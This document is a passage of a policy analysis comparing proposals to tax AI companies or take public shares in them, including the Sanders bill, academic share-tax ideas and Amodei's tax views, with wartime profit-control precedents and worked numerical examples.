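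This report's evidence of Trump's views comes mostly from opponents. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not 50 percent. They add that Trump also liked the idea and mused that he and Sanders were not far apart economically. Trump and Altman then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement.

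If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion. Paying out a twentieth of that each year would give each American about $7. A 50 percent stake would give each American about $74 a year at the same payout rate.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach a form of corruption, in which companies bribe Trump to hold off regulation. They have not shown that such a bargain exists, but a company that offers shares to a government scrutinizing it creates a conflict of interest even if everyone means well. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect negotiated stakes to carry no votes and worry that a later administration could undo them in private. One advantage of consent is that a company that agreed to hand over its shares could not easily claim that the government had seized them. The government's authority to accept the shares might still be in doubt, as it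 is at Intel.

The professors think companies should prefer a statute too, because it would be predictable. They point out that executive directives abruptly forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. However, a share tax would not prevent another such order.

### Amodei's case for taxes

Amodei wants the government to tax AI companies if the technology does lasting damage to employment. In his January essay, he had called for a more progressive tax system, either general or aimed at AI profits. He warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026).

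In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor on a large scale, a substantial part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. "Taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. He gave no rate and did not define a relevant company.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its own framework, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, Anthropic would widen access to government-created savings accounts for citizens and let the accounts, which can now hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance. It considers new taxes, basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity only at unprecedented levels. Sanders's bill names Anthropic as a supporter of an AI wealth fund,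 but the company reserves that idea for the worst case in its framework and is unsure about it even then. Anthropic would pay its "fair share" if AI companies made transformative profits, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Waiting makes more sense for a tax on profits than for a stake, because a profit tax can start in the year the profits arrive. A government that waits ten years to take shares can still take half the company, but investors who sold in the meantime will keep their gains, and the loss will fall on whoever bought from them.

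In an op-ed for The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar called for an AI tax to fund a federal jobs program inspired by the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Depression.

### What each claim rests on

| | Sanders bill | Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Trump and OpenAI talks | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies with AI sales above $200 million | AI companies, perhaps with small ones exempt | OpenAI, and possibly other leading developers | "Relevant companies," or people with capital gains |
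| Form of payment | New shares, half the company | New shares, at a rate short of control | Shares, reportedly 5% | Cash |
| Who controls the shares | Seven-member commission | A public fund, or citizens directly | Not settled | No shares involved |
| Trigger | Annual sales | Classification as an AI company | Negotiated agreement | Large and lasting job loss |
| Who benefits | All Americans, through payments and services | The public, including creators and displaced workers | The public, on terms not settled | People who need long-term income support |
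| Main ground | Public data | Public data, job loss, bias and concentrated wealth | Sharing AI's gains | Job loss |
| Covers a company that took no public money | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it agrees | Yes |

None of these proposals depends on public underwriting. Bearer-Friend and Polcz come closest by arguing that a tax on AI would recover some of the help the industry has already received through the income tax. This minor argument in their article would justify recovering the value of the tax breaks, but not taking half the company.

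The findings of Sanders's bill call AI a public resource because its value comes from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, which companies used without permission or payment. There is a small precedent for paying such a claim in shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, settled a class action over its use of people's data by giving the class a 23 percent stake.

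The claim doesn't match the bill very well. Making a network switch doesn't require training a model, yet a company selling switches to AI data centers would owe half its shares too. The data also came from people all over the world, but only Americans would receive payments.

Mulligan's 2026 paper, which he described in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, uses a rule from game theory to separate what developers contribute to a model's value from what the public contributes through its data. The rule, called the Shapley value, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion, and neither the developer's work nor the public's data is worth anything alone. Whichever joins second adds the full $100 billion, so each is due $50 billion, which matches Sanders's 50 percent. If the developer could have built a $60 billion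 model with data it owned or licensed, its share rises to $80 billion and the public's falls to $20 billion.

An argument based on company size better supports a tax on very large companies, and $200 million in sales is a low threshold for such a tax. An argument based on job loss supports a broader tax than any of these proposals. A bank that replaces 10,000 clerks with AI may gain as much as the company that sold it the model, but the Sanders bill would not apply to the bank.

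### Objections and replies

A government that owns half of a company may hesitate to regulate it. If regulators halted a dangerous model and a $1.5 trillion company's shares fell by 20 percent, the fund would lose $150 billion and Congress could spend $7.5 billion less each year. Sanders would put the shares under an independent commission that must publish its votes and pursue public safety. This helps, but Congress, which writes the safety laws, would still have less money to spend.

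The commission would also own half of every competitor. To prevent collusion, the bill bars it from voting in any way that coordinates rival companies' conduct. That could defeat one of Sanders's aims, to let the public slow AI down. The commission could press one company to delay a risky model, but it might break the law if it asked all of them to delay at once.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected that the plan would give the government a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill bars the fund from rescuing insolvent companies, but Congress could still use other money. If every household received a yearly payment that depended on AI shares, Congress would face strong pressure to protect those companies. A 5 percent stake would create much less pressure.

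Cameron argues that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind typical sovereign wealth funds, such as those of Norway and Alaska. Alaska's fund receives money from oil and can spread it across many investments, while the Sanders fund would start with all its wealth in one industry. Even Alaska's payments vary, falling from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill.

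The bigger problem is raising cash for the fund's payout. Private owners would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so a company would have to distribute 5 percent of its market value every year to cover that payout. For Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, that is $75 billion a year. Fortune reported that the company had told investors in 2025 that it expected to break even by the end of 2028. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the fund could sell some shares or borrow against them. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, its 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years, reducing the public's influence.

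Paying the tax in shares at least avoids having to value a company on the day of the tax, because half the shares are half the company at any price. Valuation matters afterward because it determines how much Congress may spend. For a privately held company, the Treasury would use the latest sale price or an appraisal. If the fund fell steadily from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion over a year, its average value would be about $5.1 trillion. Congress could then spend $255 billion, or more than 7 percent of the fund's remaining value.

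Critics also predict that the tax would hurt American companies and send AI work overseas, according to The Center Square. The bill has rules to stop companies from avoiding the tax by merging with foreign ones, but those rules would do much less to stop a founder from starting a new company abroad.

Investors would have good reason to hold back even at home, because the Sanders tax would also apply to each new company when its sales reached $200 million. After that, the company would have to give the fund one share for every new share it issued. A one-time tax on existing companies would do limited harm if everyone believed it would never be repeated, since it cannot change what those companies have already built.

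Suppose a taxed company worth $1 trillion sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center, and the data center is worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $1,010 billion.

| Owner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $500 billion | $505 billion |
| New investors | None | $10 billion |
| Original private owners | $500 billion | $495 billion |

The original owners have lost $5 billion on a project that broke even. They would gain only if the data center were worth more than $20 billion, twice its cost. An excess profits tax is meant to spare the normal return, but this rule would block many projects that earn well above it. Companies would borrow instead, or grow only as fast as their own profits allowed. Congress could fix much of this by dropping the matching rule, but companies could then dilute the public's stake.

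Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a share tax would reduce investment and could slow AI development. They think the harms of AI are worse and that demand for AI shares is probably strong enough to withstand the tax. Their guess about demand was reasonable for the noncontrolling stake they had in mind, but it is much less convincing at 50 percent with the matching rule.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect the companies to sue, arguing that the government is taking property without compensation. They respond that the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. But oyster shells are interchangeable, and courts are more likely to treat a levy as a taking when it demands a specific asset. They concede that the hardest constitutional question is whether a tax can be set as a number of shares instead of a sum of money. If the government lost, it would owe Anthropic's shareholders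 about $750 billion for half of the company.

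## Applying wartime profit controls to AI companies

The 2026 proposals would apply to AI companies whether or not they had taken public money. Wartime profit ceilings and renegotiation applied only to government work, so the amount these controls could recover today depends on how much public support AI companies receive and in what form. Most of this support comes through the tax code, and cloud and chip companies benefit most. OpenAI and Anthropic have received little directly.

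### What the public has put in

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The companies had to compete for individual orders under these contracts. The full $200 million would have equaled 1.5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The agreements did not include Anthropic, which the administration had designated a supply chain risk in February.

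IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* gives a far larger figure, $90.7 billion for the Defense Department alone. That is the potential value of 1,319 contracts with suppliers of every kind, and the government may never spend most of it. Denford, Dawson and Desouza found in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) that spending was rising sharply but the government was still experimenting.

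Tax relief is worth much more. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, counted $83 billion in federal income tax breaks for six companies in 2025 (*Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year*, 2026): Microsoft ($18.7 billion), Alphabet ($18.4 billion), Amazon ($17.4 billion), Meta ($13.7 billion), Nvidia ($6.8 billion) and JPMorgan Chase, a bank that finances data centers. The six held close to half a trillion dollars in cash (Groz, *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year*, 2026), so they could have paid for a good deal of investment without help.

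These totals overstate what the public has permanently given up. Broadly, they measure the gap between the 21 percent federal rate and the tax companies paid that year, and part of that gap is tax that has only been delayed. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers. Deducting the full cost immediately saves it $2.1 billion in tax this year. Spreading the deduction over five years would save the same total in installments. If the company's accounts spread the cost over five years, the first-year gap would be about $1.7 billion, but at 5 percent interest the early deduction is worth only about $190 million. However, a company whose spending grows every year can keep postponing the tax.

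Some of the tax relief rewarded spending companies had already done. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the 2025 tax law would give corporations $67 billion in 2026 for past research. In December 2025, her office put that year's cost of write-offs for equipment bought before the law passed at $16 billion. Both figures cover every industry. Amazon, Meta and Palantir, a data-analysis company, have disclosed that they will benefit from the research provision, according to Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations*. Meta also claims the research credit on its AI data center equipment, according to ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) says the code also subsidizes borrowing to build data centers.

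States give tax relief too. Thirty-six have tax incentives for data centers, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). Texas expects its sales tax exemption to cost $3.2 billion over two years, according to *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (Cobler, 2026). Three years earlier, the state comptroller had forecast about $180 million for the 2027–28 budget. Ohio's exemption cost more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over ten times the original forecast, according to *数据中心“免税红利”生变* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news report.

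Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that a generally available exemption for business purchases is not a subsidy, because it makes the tax system more neutral. This argument works well for a rule that covers every company's equipment, but less well for an exemption that a legislature wrote only for data centers. By the same test, the federal write-offs are a poor reason to recapture an AI company's profits but not a steel mill's, because steel mills can use them too.

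In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private companies could build AI data centers and power plants. That November it announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation, a power company, to help reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. The loan costs the public little if Constellation repays it, and the benefit to Microsoft is indirect. Also in November, OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal guarantee for data center borrowing, but the company then said it didn't want one.

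Research is the oldest form of public support, and nobody can put a price on it. The U.S. Air Force paid for early work on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AI companies now use to train their models. Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in Toronto. Anyone could use the published results without paying, including foreign companies and firms that later failed. This is a stronger argument for a general tax on profits than for a special claim on a few American companies.

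| | Direct or tax support | Revenue and private money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pentagon award of up to $200 million | $13 billion revenue in 2025; $122 billion raised in one round in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pentagon award of up to $200 million, before its exclusion | $33.1 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026; $141 billion raised before its share offering and $81.3 billion in it |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia | $75 billion in federal income tax breaks in 2025 | The four largest North American cloud companies may spend $917 billion on data centers in 2026 |

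Jack & Heintz started with a $4 million federal loan, whereas private investors took nearly all the risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, and 赵 (2026), *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*. The Anthropic figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*; Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*; and CBS News (2026), *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The $917 billion is a Morgan Stanley forecast that 金融界 reported.

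### The conditions behind wartime recovery

| Condition | War contractors | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government was the main buyer | Usually | No |
| Officials could separate government sales | Yes, with some accounting work | Only in part |
| Officials could audit costs | Yes, with a large staff | Company totals, but not easily the federal share |
| Profits were large and current | Often | Not yet |
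| The emergency was short and the public backed controls | Yes | No |

Companies that did most of their business with the government still accounted for 74 percent of the later Renegotiation Board's findings of excessive profit from fiscal 1970 to 1973, according to GAO. Few AI companies depend on the government that heavily. The closest is probably Palantir, which got 53.7 percent of its 2025 revenue, or $2.4 billion, from government contracts, according to the consultancy TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. ITEP lists Palantir among 114 profitable corporations that paid no federal income tax that year. In the Second World War, taxes would have captured most of what renegotiation recovered, but a refund from a company that pays no income tax would be almost entirely new revenue for the government.

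Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. An agency that uses Claude may therefore be Amazon's customer, and an official would have to trace the sale through both companies' books. Training costs are even harder to allocate, because the same model serves every buyer. The 1951 Act let the Board exempt contracts where nobody could practicably separate the profits on government work from the rest, according to *An Economic Perspective on the Law of Excessive Profits Recovery*. An AI company would have had a good case for that exemption.

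Auditors would have better accounts than the wartime boards did, since a listed company must publish audited figures. But those figures don't show how much the company spent on serving the Pentagon. The Defense Department's awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules and don't appear on the government's public spending website, according to the journalist Jack Poulson. Auditors would also need to check the prices that related companies charge each other. OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, about $17.2 billion in 2025, roughly half of everything it spent.

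Current profits are large, but mostly at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported $315 billion of U.S. profit for 2025 and paid 4.9 percent of it in federal income tax (Gardner 2026, *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*). OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year. Anthropic was close to breaking even in the first half of 2026, with an operating loss of $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, recorded because investors valued the company more highly and its convertible notes had therefore become more valuable. A statute based on net profit would have recovered nothing from either company.

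The political condition is the hardest to judge. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes interest in sharing AI wealth from both Senator Sanders and President Trump, a wider range of support than most taxes get. But support for a dividend does not imply support for profit controls, and no identifiable event would end the AI boom as an armistice ends a war.

### One company under five mechanisms

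Consider an invented AI company with revenue of $60 billion and a market value of $1 trillion. It sells $3 billion of services to federal agencies at a margin of 18.5 percent, the wartime average before renegotiation, so its federal profit is $555 million. The rest of the business loses money. The calculation for this year assumes that:

- the company's overall loss is $5 billion, so its costs are $65 billion
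- every federal sale is subject to the ceiling or the review, and no earlier losses count
- the company owes no income tax, so it gets no credit for tax already paid
- the government receives 5 percent of the shares for nothing, and the company's total value does not change

A 10 percent ceiling would leave the company $300 million of its federal profit and return $255 million to the government. Renegotiation down to 10.8 percent, the average after wartime renegotiation, would recover $231 million. An excess profits tax and a windfall clause would raise nothing, because the company has no overall profit. The 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion.

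Now suppose the company succeeds and earns $400 billion in a year. This requires more assumptions:

- revenue is $1 trillion, but federal sales are still $3 billion at an 18.5 percent margin
- the company pays the full 21 percent income tax, with no old losses left to deduct, and gets credit for tax already paid on any refund
- the excess profits tax follows the 1950 law, adding 30 percent on profits above about 8 percent of invested capital, which is $500 billion
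- the windfall clause uses the rates that O'Keefe and colleagues offered as an illustration, with world output at $120 trillion
- the shares are worth 20 times after-tax profit, and the company has issued no new ones
- each mechanism applies alone

| | Loss of $5 billion | Profit of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% ceiling | $255 million | $201 million |
| Renegotiation to 10.8% | $231 million | $182 million |
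| Excess profits tax | Nothing | $108 billion |
| Windfall clause | Nothing | $2.8 billion |
| 5% stake | Shares worth $50 billion | Shares worth $316 billion |

The ceiling and renegotiation recover slightly less in the good year only because ordinary tax has already taken 21 percent of the refund. Neither applies to the other $399 billion or so in profit. Even if federal sales grew to $50 billion at the same margin, the ceiling would recover only $4.25 billion before the tax credit, about 1 percent of the company's profit.

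The exact credit affects the excess profits tax less than it did in the 1940s because the company's profit is so large. If invested capital were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the tax would rise from $108 billion to about $118 billion. The rate matters much more. Under the 1943 law, the 80 percent cap would have applied, and the company would have paid $320 billion in total tax instead of $192 billion.

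The stake gives the public the most in the loss year, but in shares, not cash. In the good year, the government would receive $15.8 billion in dividends if the company paid out all of its after-tax profit, and less otherwise. Three good years of the excess profits tax would raise slightly more than the whole stake is worth. The stake's value also changes with the share price. At the offer price of $83, 5 percent of Anthropic was worth $75 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, which made the same 5 percent worth about $88 billion.

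Such a stake would bring little influence at a company structured like Anthropic, where a single special share gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

A claim to $50 billion of shares is also hard to justify with $3 billion of government purchases, because the government received the services it ordered. Public underwriting could justify a refund of a few hundred million dollars, but a claim to 5 percent of the company needs another basis, such as the use of public data or job losses.

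The company could easily avoid the smaller refunds. At an 18.5 percent margin, federal work costs $2.445 billion, or 3.8 percent of the company's total costs, but brings in 5 percent of its revenue. If the company divided its costs in proportion to revenue, federal work would bear $3.25 billion and show a loss, so there would be nothing to recover. Shifting $255 million, or 0.4 percent of total costs, to federal work would bring the federal margin down to 10 percent, and the company could do this by assigning federal work a slightly larger share of one training run.

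In the good year, the company would instead argue that federal customers should bear more of the cost of training. Federal sales would be 0.3 percent of revenue, and the same share of the $600 billion in costs is $1.8 billion. The federal margin would be 40 percent, and the company would owe $900 million under a 10 percent ceiling, before the tax credit. Because the company's preferred allocation method depends on how the year turns out, the government should settle the method when it signs the contract.

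### Design lessons and their exceptions

A statute is safer than a pledge if investors may later press a company to change its mind, as they did over OpenAI's profit caps. According to Anthropic's filing, a trust will choose a majority of the directors but has no right to any of the money, so the public has no financial claim there to lose. Yet Google kept its promise to give about 1 percent of its equity and profits to a foundation, while Congress let the Renegotiation Act lapse, so a pledge that costs a company little may outlast an unpopular law. Governments should rely less on voluntary pledges when more money is at stake.

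Agreeing on terms before the gain appears is usually fairer, since the company can refuse. But such terms can still allow a windfall, as when a Vietnam-era pump manufacturer's profit soared after orders surged. One possible solution is to reset the price every few months, as the War Department's 1943 contracts did. If an agency pays $10 for a unit of AI service that costs $8 to provide, and the cost falls to $4, the margin rises from 20 to 60 percent. Resetting the price to $5 would restore the original margin.

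Retroactive recovery is easiest to defend for support that was also retroactive. A tax break granted years after a company finished its research cannot have persuaded the company to do that research, so recovering the money would not have discouraged the work. Recovery would still make companies less willing to rely on future tax rules.

Reviewing total annual profit is more practical than reviewing each contract, but the total can hide a very profitable product, as it probably did at McDonnell Douglas. For an AI company, the total should cover only federal work, with separate figures for large products. If officials counted the whole business, the hypothetical company's $5 billion loss would hide all of its federal profit.

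Companies need stated standards to plan, but a clear standard can still be bad, as the shipbuilding ceilings were. The Renegotiation Board's unwritten practice was no better. GAO found that the Board had generally not let a company earn a higher rate on government work than on its other business. Applied to the invented company, that practice would take the entire $555 million in the loss year and nothing in the year when it earned $400 billion. A sounder rule would compare federal margins with those of similar suppliers and state how much extra a company could keep for taking risks and cutting costs.

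Exemptions should be few, although the 1944 law's exemption for small contractors saved a great deal of work at little cost. The exemption for standard commercial articles would be far more damaging today. The invented company makes 95 percent of its sales to other customers, far above the 55 percent that the exemption required. If it gave agencies its best commercial price, its entire federal business could be exempt. That might be right for a product with real competition, but an agency that can use only one model, perhaps because it has built its systems around it, needs more protection.

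If decisions were public, a company could check whether officials had treated it like its competitors. But the wartime boards worked in private and settled thousands of cases quickly, and some AI contracts involve classified work. Publishing the method, the margin allowed to each type of supplier and the total recovered would give outsiders most of what they need without revealing a company's costs. Secrecy about contract awards is harder to defend. Poulson reports that the administration has also begun phasing out anonymous access to the main federal database of contracts.

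An end date makes an emergency measure easier to accept. Congress repealed the excess profits taxes or let them expire soon after each war, but AI profits may take years to arrive. A tax like the Korean War's, which lasted three and a half years, would raise nothing from a company that lost money throughout that period. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its losses to continue. A permanent tax with a high allowance for normal returns would avoid this problem, since it would collect little until profits were large. For renegotiation, which needs staff even in quiet years, a fixed date for congressional review makes more sense.

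### The objection that AI is too different

War contractors sold weapons to a government that urgently needed them, whereas AI companies compete to sell to millions of people and businesses. Most of the AI companies' value lies in profits they have yet to earn, and most public support reaches the industry through tax rules that other industries can also use. One argument is that, for these reasons, a government that copied the wartime controls would collect a few hundred million dollars and deter hundreds of billions in investment.

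The objection is largely right about profit ceilings and contract renegotiation, which would recover about $250 million a year from a trillion-dollar company. It is weaker against the excess profits tax, which applied regardless of who the customer was.

Some of the difficulties with wartime profit controls had little to do with war and could recur with AI companies. A rule that takes the last dollar of profit encourages any company to spend that dollar instead. OpenAI's research and development cost $19.2 billion in 2025, more than its revenue, so extra training runs could easily absorb a taxable profit. Demand for AI can also surge, as demand for military supplies did in wartime. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times its revenue a year earlier, and a buyer who fixed a price at the start of such a boom could badly misjudge the seller's costs, as the Navy and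 the Army often did.

American companies kept building factories under high taxes in the First World War, but the government was determined to buy what they made. AI developers have no such assurance. Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz, and must find customers to pay for it. Wartime expansion is therefore weak evidence that a heavy tax would leave AI investment unharmed. A generous allowance and full deduction of losses would reduce the risk, but the size of the reduction can't be estimated from the wartime record.

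The government also has less bargaining power than it did in 1942, when it could compel a manufacturer to fill its orders. The hypothetical company could stop selling to federal agencies. Under a 10 percent profit ceiling, it would still earn $300 million a year from them, so it would probably stay if the paperwork cost less than that. It would have much more reason to leave if federal work exposed its other $57 billion of sales to the same review.
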